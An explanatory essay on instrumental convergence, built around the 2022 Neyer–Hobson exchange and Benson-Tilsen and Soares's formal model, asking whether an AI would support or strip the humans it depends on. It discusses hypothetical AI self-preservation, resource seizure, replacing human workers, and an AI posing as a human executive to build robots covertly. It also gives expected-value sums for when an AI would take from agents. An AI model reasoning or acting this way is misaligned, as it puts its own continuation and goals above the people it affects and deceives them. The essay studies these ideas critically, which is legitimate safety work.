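# Would an AI support the agents it depends on? Dependence, replacement and cooperation between agents with different goals

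## The claim and the dispute over it

AI systems run on physical machines, which wear out. Suppose a processor fails in the data centre that houses an AI. The AI may well detect the failure, but it cannot replace the processor itself. A technician has to do that, using a new processor that somebody has ordered, a factory has made, and ships and lorries have carried, probably across several borders. If the factory has gone bankrupt, or the countries along the route have stopped trading, the technician will have no new processor to install, however intelligent the AI is.

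The case comes from *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022), which points out that the same problem threatens memory chips, network cables, batteries, cooling pumps and fans. An AI's dependency chain consists of all the things and agents whose failure would stop it from running or block its repair. A supplier is any agent in this chain, human or artificial. The chain includes the suppliers' own suppliers, so it extends beyond the technician to the firms that make the chip-making machines. To support a supplier is to spend resources, or forgo gains, to keep it working. Support does not imply kindness, since a carter who whips his horse still supports it by feeding it.

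Mark Neyer thought that almost any AI would have reason to support its suppliers, even if it cared nothing for them. Donald Hobson replied that humans are poor workers compared with advanced robots, and that Neyer had no consistent account of why agents with different aims would cooperate. Their disagreement depends on some vocabulary that both took for granted.

### Goals, and the means to them

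A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is what it wants because it helps to achieve something else. "Wants" here describes what the agent's choices aim at and need not imply any feeling. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi, or to fill the future with paperclips. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, a view he called the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, we can't infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it will care about people, and the question about suppliers becomes a question about instrumental goals. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi might still find the technician worth keeping as a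 means to that goal.

Theorists often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maker, the number could be the count of paperclips at the end. When the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Hobson's complaint concerned agents with "totally different utility functions", but such agents need not be enemies. A paperclip maker and a staple maker rank the possible futures differently and might fight over the last tonne of steel, but both would want the power station to keep running.

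Convergent instrumental goals are instrumental goals that serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The idea owes much to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which called them "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The paper's list includes self-improvement, self-protection, protecting the utility function from tampering, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. A later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Nobody built it to want money, but it would benefit from extra money because it could then buy chess books and hire chess tutors. Hiring tutors is also an example of how acquiring resources can mean paying other agents for their work.

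Bostrom gave the idea its best-known formulation, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent's goal more likely to be realized, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better cognition, better technology, and more resources. His reasoning about self-preservation is typical. If an agent's final goal extends into the future, the agent can in many scenarios do more for that goal by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. An agent whose goal ends this evening has no such reason, and presumably won't need a technician tomorrow. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel. He remarked that nobody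 has a drive to fill out a tax return, although doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies.

The thesis covers a range of goals and a range of situations, and the range of situations probably matters more to the dispute about suppliers. Keeping a technician alive could serve nearly any final goal, but only where the AI needs a technician. Bostrom gave similar examples. He noted that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own, and that software that can easily copy itself need not care much about the fate of one particular machine.

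The thesis is open to question. In a draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to ask what follows if an agent's intrinsic desires are random. He found that instrumental rationality would still bias the agent's choices towards options that leave less to chance and towards preserving its existing desires.

### From Butler's letter to a formal model

The idea that dependence might make machines treat people well is older than computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Butler supposed that machines would one day rule the earth and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them, and to turn the remains of old machines into new ones. He compared this dependence to Great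 Britain's reliance on animals and foreign trade. If Britain suddenly lost both, a fearful number of people would die, and he thought machines without people would be at least as badly off.

But Butler put a limit on his argument. He wrote that machines depend entirely on people only until they develop reproductive organs of their own, in a way nobody could yet conceive, and he observed that machines were already making other machines. Despite the letter's talk of kindness, he ends it by demanding war to the death against every machine.

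Bostrom described a similar limit a century and a half later. He allowed that it might be possible to arrange things so that an AI with the goal of calculating decimals of pi would pursue it best by promoting human welfare. But if circumstances changed and the AI came to expect more decimals from destroying the human species, its conduct would change at once. He took this as a warning against relying on instrumental values to keep a very powerful AI safe.

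Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from Butler's sentence about kindness and ask when natural selection among AI systems would favour behaviour that benefits humans. In their model, selection could produce the outcome Butler conjectured without the AI systems reasoning about human welfare or deciding to cooperate, because systems whose behaviour helps them to multiply become more common. They conclude that dependence can favour helpful behaviour if humans direct their assistance to the systems that have helped them, and if the systems continue to need that assistance.

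J. Storrs Hall in 2007 and Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, were also optimistic, but for a reason that does not require the machine to depend on people. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) sets out both arguments before answering them. Waser held that cooperation, collaboration and trade are convergent instrumental goals too, and that intelligent systems must therefore become ethical. He called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", meaning a state that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. Hall expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically because they would gain from trade and comparative advantage. An agent has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than a trading partner would, even if the partner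 is better at making everything. On this argument, an AI that could manage well without people, as Butler's machines could not, might still deal with them because it would be poorer otherwise.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied with a mathematical model in which an agent gathers and spends resources across the regions of a simple universe. The agent trades and cooperates only when it gains more by doing so than by taking the resources by force or other means.

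### The exchange of 2022

Neyer argued against that model in his essay, which he posted on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He granted that the results hold if the model accurately describes an AI, but he objected that no AI could be like the agent in it, which knows its whole universe, has no body that can fail, and owns resources that never decay. He argued that a real AI would be ignorant of a great deal and would face breakdown risk, the chance that it stops working because a part fails and nothing can replace it. Its safest course might then be to take care of the other agents around it. Neyer therefore proposed that supporting the agents in its dependency chain is likely to be a convergent instrumental goal, one that Benson-Tilsen and Soares had left out. He said explicitly that he was not denying an existential risk from AI.

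Hobson answered the essay almost line by line, with some scorn. He allowed that an AI might be fragile when first switched on, but said it would soon rebuild itself out of far tougher components, and that reliance on human-made chips is a weakness it "will quickly remedy". He thought it generally bad for an agent to have other agents in its dependency chain, and added that "at the very least, humans aren't as efficient workers as advanced robots." He also thought Neyer's argument contradicted itself. Neyer had warned that an AI which copies itself creates a possible competitor, since the copy might break down or come to disagree with the original. Hobson objected that the same AI is supposed to help humans whose goals are totally different from its own, yet be too scared of an exact copy of itself to make one.

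Neyer answered a different critic, Richard Ngo, by describing humans as cheap, self-repairing, general-purpose machines "made of dirt, water, and sunlight", and asked why an AI would risk its own destruction to replace a global supply chain that already exists. Hobson responded in a second comment that an AI that could not simply manipulate everyone might pose as a human chief executive, set up a small company that makes robots, and let the robots multiply somewhere remote. It would not matter if the robots took ten times as long as humans over every task, provided that they were reliable and the AI could build up from there. Unlike the argument about efficiency, this one would hold even if the robots were worse workers than people.

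Ngo, who works on AI safety, began by doubting that these problems would trouble a capable AI for long. He could imagine an AI that trusts its copies much more than the rest of the world. He asked for the strongest case that breakdown risk would remain serious at least until the AI invented some particular capability, and whether nanotechnology was the only realistic way out. He then drew a distinction that Neyer had not, between an AI "suddenly killing humans" and its "gradually automating away all humans". He thought the essay was a good argument against the first but no argument against the second. He added that rulers who need cheap labour have often enslaved people instead of treating them gently.

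Neyer welcomed the distinction. He said the conversation could now be about an AI that tries to keep people alive until it manages to replace them, and he suggested a warning sign, a sealed data centre whose machines repair everything inside it. He agreed that enslavement was a risk but still doubted that anything much cheaper than a human being would turn up. Another commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, objected to Ngo's habit of asking what he would do if he were the AI. Salosensaari argued that whether an AI would gain from copying itself, or could run a chip factory without people, depends on how it is built and what it knows, and that somebody has to make the case for each step.

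These sources differ in kind, and none of them reports any measurements. The formal model appeared in a workshop paper at an artificial intelligence conference, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper has definitions and proofs, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems are not mathematically difficult. Neyer called himself an amateur and an "autodidact outsider"; his relevant experience was a job in data-centre reliability at Google, where he found it very hard to get a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably. The replies to him are forum comments, which contain more assertion than argument but put the points of disagreement more bluntly than the paper does.

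### Three claims

The exchange runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

1. The support claim: an AI would support the agents it depends on, whatever its final goal.
2. The replacement claim: humans are inefficient workers, so an AI would replace them.
3. The cooperation claim: agents with different utility functions would go on cooperating. Hobson, and anyone who sides with him, holds that they would not.

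The word "whatever" makes the support claim a little stronger than Neyer's own wording, since he said only that support is likely to be convergent. The claim also covers only agents in the dependency chain, so it does not apply to a person whom the AI never needed, even indirectly.

The replacement claim is that robots would be better workers than people and that an AI would therefore switch to them. But the AI might keep its human workers even if robots were better, because switching might not be worth the cost and danger. Robots might also be worse workers, as in Hobson's story of the remote robots, and the AI might still switch to them to get rid of people who could turn against it.

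The cooperation claim is the most general of the three and covers agents that do not need each other. It applies to Hall's traders, and also to an AI and its copies if the copies' goals can diverge, as Neyer feared.

Even if the support claim is entirely true, it covers people only while they are in the dependency chain, and replacement takes them out of it. The replacement claim therefore limits the support claim without contradicting it, and Ngo and Neyer had more or less reached this point when their exchange stopped. An AI that no longer needs people might still trade with them, keep a promise it had found some way to bind itself to, or leave them alone for fear of a fight. Whether it would do any of these things is a question about cooperation, and the same question applies to whatever replaces people. If the robots that take over the technicians' work are agents with goals of their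 own, the AI will still depend on suppliers it has to get along with.

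## A formal model in which a powerful agent takes what it can

Neyer and Hobson were arguing about what a mathematical result means for real machines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had proved that a certain kind of agent will draw resources from places it cares nothing about if it can use those resources elsewhere. Buying something counts as drawing resources, so the theorems don't prove that the agent would plunder its suppliers.

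The model is meant to predict what kind of thing an agent will do, but not its particular plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing chess against a very strong program. A weak player cannot guess the program's next move but can be fairly sure who will win.

### Regions, actions and resources

The universe in the model consists of *n* regions, and time passes in steps. At each step, region *i* is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action for every region. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action there, so events in one region can affect another only by changing the resources available to the agent.

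The agent holds a pool of resources. At each step it divides them among the regions, and it can keep some in reserve. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, although it can always choose an action called HALT, which needs no resources. An action may use up the resources, return them or produce new ones. The pool for the next step consists of the reserve and any resources that the actions return or produce. Resources can be energy, metal or technologies. For example, the agent might be unable to do anything in a distant region until it has acquired the resources that represent a spacecraft.

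A strategy is a full schedule of actions and allocations from the first step to the last, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources for each action when the time comes to take it. The agent has a utility function Uᵢ for each region, and its total utility is the sum:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s is the state of the whole universe at the end, and utility depends only on that state. A region could spend a thousand steps in ruins without lowering the agent's utility, as long as its final state was good. The agent picks a feasible strategy with the highest total utility.

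Benson-Tilsen and Soares suppose that people live in one of the regions, *h*. The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ has the same value for every state the region could be in. An agent indifferent to *h* would rank a city there no higher than a crater, and it would act in *h* only to get resources to use elsewhere.

### Cheap lunches and three theorems

Suppose the agent puts a tonne of steel into a region. If it gets back only the steel, or nothing, its action was null, because it produced no new resources. If it gets back a generator, the action was non-null, even if the steel is lost. If it gets back both the steel and the generator, the action was non-null and also preserved resources. Let Rᵢ be the set of resources that go into region *i* and Rᵢ′ the set that comes out. An action is null when Rᵢ′ ⊆ Rᵢ, and it preserves resources when Rᵢ′ ⊇ Rᵢ.

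A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region which all preserve resources, and at least one of which is non-null. The agent may have to put resources into the region first, but it gets them all back and more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later produce more than that. Their definition is narrower than the example, because it requires every step to return what it used, and the energy used to make solar panels only comes back later. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources from the agent at the start.

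Suppose that a strategy *b* is optimal, that the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and that region *i* offers a cheap lunch compatible with *b*, meaning one that borrows only resources that *b* leaves idle or assigns to region *i* anyway. Then, by Theorem 1, at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*, so the agent might act there. If *b* already includes such an action, there is nothing to prove. If it doesn't, the agent can take the lunch in region *i* and follow *b* everywhere else. The lunch returns all it borrows at each step, so the agent still has the resources for everything in *b*. The other regions end up as they would under *b*, and the agent does not care how region *i* ends up, so the total utility is the same. A free lunch borrows nothing, so it is compatible with every strategy.

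This means that the agent can take the cheap lunch, but not that it has a reason to. Theorem 2 shows when it does. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any new resources from region *i*. Let V be the utility it can get from them with the proceeds of a cheap lunch in region *i*. If the agent is indifferent to region *i* and V > u, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. Because the agent is indifferent to region *i*, the region adds the same constant, k, to its utility whatever happens there. A strategy with only null actions in region *i* can therefore reach at most u + k, while taking the cheap lunch gives V + k, which is more.

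Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about region *i*, though only up to a point. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the best and worst utility the region could contribute. If V > u + Δᵢ, every optimal strategy again includes a non-null action there. Even if the lunch leaves the region in its worst state, the agent gets at least V + min Uᵢ. That is more than u + Δᵢ + min Uᵢ, which equals u + max Uᵢ, the most it could get if it took nothing and the region were in its best state. So the agent's concern for a region protects that region from interference only if it outweighs what the agent could gain elsewhere.

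### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0 or 1, which are both ordered states, or X, which is disordered. At each step, the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Each region has a weight, and the agent's utility is the weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region at the end.

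Suppose region *h* has four ordered bits and a weight of 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. Region *a* has four bits, all at 0, and a weight of 1. The agent starts with no energy. If it burns all four bits in *h*, it gets four units of energy and can set all four bits in *a* to 1, for a utility of 4. If it leaves *h* alone, it has to burn some of the bits in *a* to get the energy to set the others. Burning one lets it set one, burning two lets it set the remaining two, and burning three leaves only one to set, so its utility is at most 2. In the terms of Theorem 2, u is 2 and V is 4, so every optimal strategy takes something from *h*, and in this case it takes all four bits.

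Now suppose all four bits in *h* are 1 and *h* has a positive weight, w. The agent can lose at most 4w in *h*, so by Theorem 3 it will interfere if 4 > 2 + 4w, that is, if w is less than one half. If w is more than one half, the agent does best to leave *h* unchanged.

This is an exception to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's remark that the agent does not leave *h* alone, whatever its values are, and it arises because *h* already matches what the agent values. Suppose instead that the people in *h* want to preserve the pattern 1010. An agent that gives *h* a low weight will burn the pattern for energy. An agent that gives *h* a high weight will turn it into 1111, because it values 1s and not patterns. More generally, if *h* has any positive weight and contains two 0s, the agent can always gain by burning one for the energy to set the other to 1, so *h* never ends up with more than one 0.

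The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objected that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's human designers, who could simply give *h* a large one. The agent would then move resources into *h* from regions it cares about less. This is a fair objection to reading the theorems as a prediction of disaster, but the 1010 case suggests that a large weight would not be enough. The designers would also have to get Uₕ right, so that it rewards what the people there want. (Thorstad's version of the Bit Universe differs a little from the original. He adds up utility over all the steps and treats the 0s as already spent, whereas in the original only the final state counts and the agent can burn a 0 as easily as a 1.)

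Thorstad also pointed out that the conclusion falls far short of catastrophe. An agent that makes trade-offs between regions will probably sometimes take from *h* to benefit another region, but most governments make trade-offs of this kind. It does not follow that the agent would take enough to disempower humanity permanently. The wording of the theorems supports this, since a single non-null action at a single step satisfies their conclusion. The agent in the small case burns all of *h* because it can use all four units of energy. If only one bit in *a* had been at 0, the agent would have needed one unit and could have left the other three bits in *h* alone without losing any utility.

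### Taking by trade and taking by force

In the Bit Universe, the agent can get energy only by burning something, and no region yields more if the agent leaves it intact, so every action that produces resources also destroys something. The general model has no such restriction. If the agent gives its tonne of steel to the people in *h* in exchange for a generator, it gains a resource it did not have before. This trade isn't a cheap lunch, because the agent does not get the steel back, so the existence of such a trade would not be enough to make Theorem 2 or 3 apply. But where the theorems do apply, the agent can satisfy their conclusion by trading, because a trade is a non-null action. The theorems therefore show that the agent will not ignore the region, but not that it will strip it.

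Whether the agent trades with people or takes their resources depends on which yields more, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge in discussing Waser's argument about trade and cooperation. They accept his argument only insofar as trading with people is the easiest way to get resources out of the region where people live. They call this a reasonable assumption as long as the machine is not much more powerful than the human race as a whole. They worry about a machine with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead great enough to let it dominate the world. Such a machine might gain far more than trade would bring by rearranging the region completely, for example by filling it with robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. If nothing in its utility function counted against this, it would do so, with little regard for whether people could still live there.

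In some places they state the conclusion more strongly, writing that an agent without preferences about a region will strip it "whenever doing so yields net resources". But a net gain from stripping is not enough, because the agent might gain more by keeping the region productive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the work in *New paper* (2015), which uses the milder word "extract", a word that also covers buying a region's produce. The announcement adds the condition that the resources must be worth more than the cost of extracting them.

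Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region yields 1 unit of resources per step as long as the agent spends 0.25 units per step on its upkeep, or 4 units once if the agent strips it. Keeping the region yields 0.75 units per step after upkeep, which adds up to 3.75 units after five steps and 4.5 after six. From the sixth step on, keeping the region therefore yields more than stripping it, so an agent that will need resources for a long time has a reason to provide the upkeep, which is a form of support.

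The comparison depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent can strip the region at any time, then over ten steps it would do better still to keep the region for nine steps and strip it on the tenth. That brings in 6.75 + 4 = 10.75 units, against 7.5 for keeping it throughout. If the agent could fill the stripped region with machines that also brought in 0.75 units per step, it would have no reason to wait, because it could collect the 4 units at once and lose nothing afterwards. The robotic laboratories are an example of this.

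Benson-Tilsen and Soares also consider the possibility, which they attribute to Tipler, that resources are so abundant that a powerful AI would leave humanity alone. They reply that having plenty elsewhere is no reason to refuse more. Even if an AI could harvest sunlight more easily in the asteroid belt, it would strip the Earth as well unless doing so used more resources than it gained. They doubt that stripping the Earth would use that much, since a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries an average of around 100 million joules of chemical energy in its plants and other living matter.

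On these figures, burning every living thing in the region would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. But the sun would still shine on the bare ground, so the agent could burn the forest and then collect the sunlight too. Destroying something reduces the agent's future income only if that income depends on it, as it does with a technician, whose work stops if the technician dies. The figures are therefore a reason to expect that an AI would not spare people whose land holds energy it could use, but they are little guide to how it would treat people whose work it needs.

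### What the model leaves out

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the model's division into regions and particular rules for resources make it narrow, while the instrumental convergence thesis is about a wide range of situations. He concludes that such results can give only limited support to a general thesis. Using a more abstract framework of his own, he finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but also that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its final goals. The idea is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's grim prediction about trade also depends on the agent being very powerful.

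Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that later theorists have mostly built on a different model, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In this model, an agent has more power in a state from which it can better achieve a range of possible goals. For most ways of assigning rewards, the agent does better to keep its options open than to let itself be shut down. The model does not divide the world into regions that an agent might strip or trade with, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad responds with Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it could leave the agent fewer others to interact with.

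The model leaves out some things that matter directly to an AI with suppliers. Neyer pointed out the first three simplifications below, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded the other three.

- The agent has total knowledge. It picks the best of all feasible strategies, so it has to know the state of every region and the result of every action. A real AI would rely on sensors, and Neyer imagines one planning to extract huge quantities of gas from an empty hole because a probe has broken.
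- The agent is not made of its resources. It owns and spends them, but if they all ran out it would still be there, choosing among whatever actions need no resources. Neyer would represent an AI as a network of processors, cables, sensors and power equipment, with links to show which parts depend on which.
- Resources do not decay. An action can use them up, but anything the agent keeps in reserve passes unchanged to the next step. Neyer would give every resource a random chance of failing at each step.
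- The agent has unlimited computing power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that no real system can literally maximize expected utility. They think the model indicates what a powerful system would do if it could figure out how, and that it is not suited to working out when a limited system would start to behave this way.
- The agent is not embedded in its environment, which is close to Neyer's point about what it is made of. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a makeshift remedy: if certain regions enter certain states, the agent loses every action that has any effect, and this represents its death. The remedy is crude, but it could represent a supplier. If one of those regions contained the agent's only power station, even an agent indifferent to the people there would avoid ruining the region before its work was done.
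- Other agents appear only as part of the scenery. The agent has some general method of predicting what its actions will lead to in a region, whether or not anybody lives there. People in *h* can resist or trade in the model only if the rules for how *h* changes already include their responses, so the model does not analyse how two agents of similar power would compete or bargain.

Neyer thought that each of his three simplifications did little harm on its own. If an agent lacked knowledge, the model could treat knowledge as one more resource to acquire. If an agent was made of its resources, that would hardly matter unless they wore out, and even then an agent that knew everything would only grow more slowly. He thought the problem came from making all three simplifications together, because an agent's own parts can fail and it may not know which ones it needs.

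Neyer also attacked Benson-Tilsen and Soares's explicit premise that resources "are never detrimental". This is true in their model, because holding a resource uses up nothing and the agent can always leave it idle. He argued that in reality, the more an agent owns, the more it has to monitor and maintain. An agent with a thousand cooling pumps would have to use some of its resources just to find out which pumps still worked.

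## How breakdown and ignorance make support worthwhile

Neyer argues that an AI that can break down, and does not fully know what keeps it running, does best to be careful with all the people, firms and governments it might depend on. The AI can inspect a pump to see whether it has stopped, but it would find it much harder to work out which people and institutions it depends on.

### Where the AI ends and the world begins

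To keep getting replacements for parts that fail, the AI needs a map of everything it depends on. But the map is stored on memory chips that can fail, it is only as accurate as the sensors that supply its data, and each query takes time and energy.

Neyer calls the most important line on this map the self–other boundary. It separates everything the AI must leave alone, or else risk harming itself, from everything it can freely use. In his example, the AI needs at least one power station to keep running, but it isn't obvious whether it should count the station as part of itself, or whether it should then also count the people who work there. He suggests, without proof, that for a sufficiently complex AI, working out where its dependencies end may be computationally intractable, meaning that no realistic amount of computing would settle it.

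If the AI draws the boundary too wide, it leaves alone some resources it could have used, so it pursues its goal more slowly, and a rival may overtake it or somebody may switch it off. Neyer adds that these dangers are smaller if the boundary includes other agents. Drawing the boundary too narrow is worse, because the AI may destroy something it cannot run without. A cautious AI will therefore draw the boundary wide and support whoever might turn out to be inside it. This is why Neyer thinks an AI may end up "extremely gentle".

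Hobson replied to Neyer that "the AI is not a total idiot." He argued that it would understand a power station at least as well as Neyer does, and would leave the existing stations standing until it had built something better. He complained that Neyer had replaced a model in which AIs know everything with an even less accurate one in which they are stupid. But even an intelligent AI could be unsure which of ten thousand small firms makes a part that it will need next year. How far this uncertainty protects the firms depends on how much a mistake would harm the AI and how easily it could avoid one.

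### Sparing, taking and finding out

The following sums are an illustration with invented numbers, and neither Neyer nor his critics used them. Suppose the AI could take an agent's resources and gain g. With probability q the agent is a supplier, in which case losing it costs the AI L. Taking then brings in g − qL on average, while sparing the agent brings in nothing and costs nothing. The AI does better to spare the agent if

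qL > g

Suppose g is 500, q is 0.001 and L is 1,000,000. The average loss from taking is 1,000, twice the gain, so taking leaves the AI 500 worse off on average. The AI therefore spares the agent, even though there is a 99.9% chance that it doesn't need the agent at all. This is a small-scale version of Neyer's argument, and it works because L is so much larger than g.

Now suppose the AI can spend 50 units to find out for certain whether the agent is a supplier. If the agent is a supplier, the AI spares it and has lost only the 50. If not, the AI takes the 500 and is left with a net gain of 450.

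| What the AI does | Result if the agent is a supplier (chance 0.001) | Result if it is not (chance 0.999) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | −999,500 | 500 | −500 |
| Spare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find out first | −50 | 450 | 449.5 |

Finding out whether it needs the agent is worth 449.5 units more to the AI than sparing the agent without knowing. An AI that checks a thousand agents like this one will, on average, strip 999 and spare the one it needs. Hobson had claimed that an AI could know exactly which agents it wanted to support, and that humans would not be among them. The sums confirm the first claim, since a well-informed AI supports only the agents it needs, but not the second, because an AI that still needs people would support them.

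Even a poor investigation would be worth carrying out. If it failed to recognise one supplier in ten, the AI would still gain about 350 units on average. The investigation would have to miss nearly 45% of suppliers before sparing everybody became the better choice.

Good's theorem, which Tarsney cites, is the general result behind this. It holds that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. Tarsney therefore counts acquiring information as a convergent instrumental goal, although he notes that real information is almost never free. So the reasoning that makes an AI careful with possible suppliers also gives it a reason to find out who they are, and each discovery may reduce the number of agents it is careful with.

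### What it costs to know

In the illustration, the AI does better by finding out than by sparing everybody only if finding out uses less than 499.5 units. If it uses more, the AI spares everybody, much as Neyer expected. Aaro Salosensaari, who defended Neyer in the comments, thought finding out could take a very large amount of resources. He asked how much computing power an AI in one data centre would need to model all the economic constraints on that data centre's upkeep, leaving aside the robots it would need to act on the model.

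A dependency chain grows quickly. If the AI has ten direct suppliers, each of those has ten of its own, and so on through four levels, it has 11,110 suppliers in all. At 50 units each, tracing them would take 555,500 units, more than a thousand times what the AI gains by taking from one agent. But the AI could reuse the map for later decisions. If the map showed that it could safely take from 2,000 other agents, it would gain 1,000,000 units, more than it used to make the map. The need to trace suppliers therefore protects people better from an AI that has little to take than from one that plans to take a great deal.

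A map also goes out of date. A small firm that the AI can do without today may be the only maker of a vital valve next year, after its competitor goes bankrupt. Investigating the firm today can't establish that the AI will never need it. In the illustration, the AI breaks even when q is 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000, so it should spare a firm it doesn't need now if the chance of needing it later is higher than that. This is probably the best way to defend Neyer's argument against Hobson, because the AI's uncertainty comes from the economy it relies on, not from a lack of intelligence. Greater intelligence might reduce that uncertainty, but probably wouldn't eliminate it while other agents run the economy.

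However, the AI's ignorance protects other agents only if the AI is aware of it. Suppose the true chance that an agent is a supplier is one in 1,000, but the AI puts it at one in 100,000. The AI then expects to lose an average of only 10 units by taking from the agent. Finding out whether the agent is a supplier would use 50 units, so the AI takes from it without checking.

Salosensaari's own examples are of AIs that need people but harm them anyway. An AI that had no idea what data centres are in the physical world might copy itself onto every one it could reach. It would then have no free computing power left to take and would have damaged people's ability to make more. Another AI might believe it could run a chip factory more efficiently than the present economy does, then try, fail and wreck the economy. Neyer's argument, by contrast, requires an AI that is ignorant of many of its suppliers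 but well aware of how much it doesn't know.

Hobson conceded that an AI would have to be somewhat careful, and he thought it not totally stupid to give it a 0.1% chance of killing itself by accident even then. A risk of that size matters more if the AI runs it repeatedly. If the AI takes from 1,000 agents in turn, and each has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of being a supplier, the chance that it hits at least one supplier is about 63%. Neyer suggested that people might be able to wait for large unaligned agents to kill themselves by accident. Hobson found this absurd, because the twentieth such AI would see the wreckage of the others and learn from it. Waiting is also a poor plan for the suppliers, because the accidents might well destroy them too.

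### From suppliers to "all complex agents"

Neyer extended the argument beyond suppliers, concluding that the safest course for an AI is "to instrumentally support all complex agents around it". He thought this vindicated Waser's belief that ethics is an attractor, if we account for how frail, ignorant, interdependent and impermanent agents are. The extension from suppliers to all complex agents is much weaker than the earlier steps in his argument.

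Complexity is a bad guide to what is in the dependency chain. A cooling pump is simple, but the AI may not be able to run without it. A remote village that trades with nobody is full of complex agents, and the chance that the AI depends on any of them is close to zero. In the illustration, the AI has a reason to spare only agents with a better than one in 2,000 chance of being suppliers. If it can easily find out which agents are suppliers, many of those lose their protection too.

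An AI can depend on a kind of worker without depending on any particular one. Suppose a hundred technicians can each replace a failed processor. All of them are certainly suppliers, so q is 1 for each. Losing one would do the AI little harm because the other ninety-nine can do the same work, but losing all of them might be fatal. The AI therefore has a strong reason to keep enough technicians and only a weak reason to keep any particular one. Such support would protect a profession or an industry better than the individual people in it.

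Complex agents can also do harm. If an agent has a probability r of doing damage D to the AI, the AI should spare it only if qL > g + rD, assuming that taking its resources would remove the danger. With r at 0.001 and D at 1,000,000, the right side is 1,500 and the left side is still 1,000, so the AI now does better to take the agent's resources. Neyer argued that if humans are unpredictable, the AI has even more reason to leave them alone and try only to stop them from fighting each other. That would be right if people were more dangerous when attacked than when left in peace, which is probably true for an AI that can't be sure of winning quickly. But this is a claim about the balance of power, and it doesn't follow from the AI's ignorance of its dependencies.

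### Which goals support would serve

Support is a convergent instrumental goal if it serves many different final goals. It serves a final goal if the AI must keep running for longer than its parts and spares will last to achieve that goal, and can't get new parts without other agents. Many goals meet these conditions for an AI in a present-day data centre, including calculating the decimals of pi and making paperclips for as long as possible.

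L grows with the time the AI has left to work. Suppose each day of running brings the AI 1,000 units closer to its goal, and losing a supplier would stop it at once. If it has T days of work left, L is 1,000T. With g at 500 and q at 0.001, it spares the agent only if more than 500 days remain. If it also has enough spare parts for 200 days, losing a supplier wouldn't stop it until they ran out, so it spares the agent only if more than 700 days remain. An AI with a short task or a large stock of spare parts therefore has little reason to support other agents.

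For some goals, support is useless or counterproductive. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spent looking after its chip suppliers would delay the milk. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to end its own existence, which would have no use for a repairman. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) points out that an agent can achieve some goals by delegating them, or by starting an irreversible process that no longer needs it. For example, an AI that wanted trees on a bare island might plant the seeds and then break down without harming its goal.

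Even where support would be useful, an AI might not provide it. Bostrom's definition of the instrumental convergence thesis combines two claims that Thorstad separates. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is not likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

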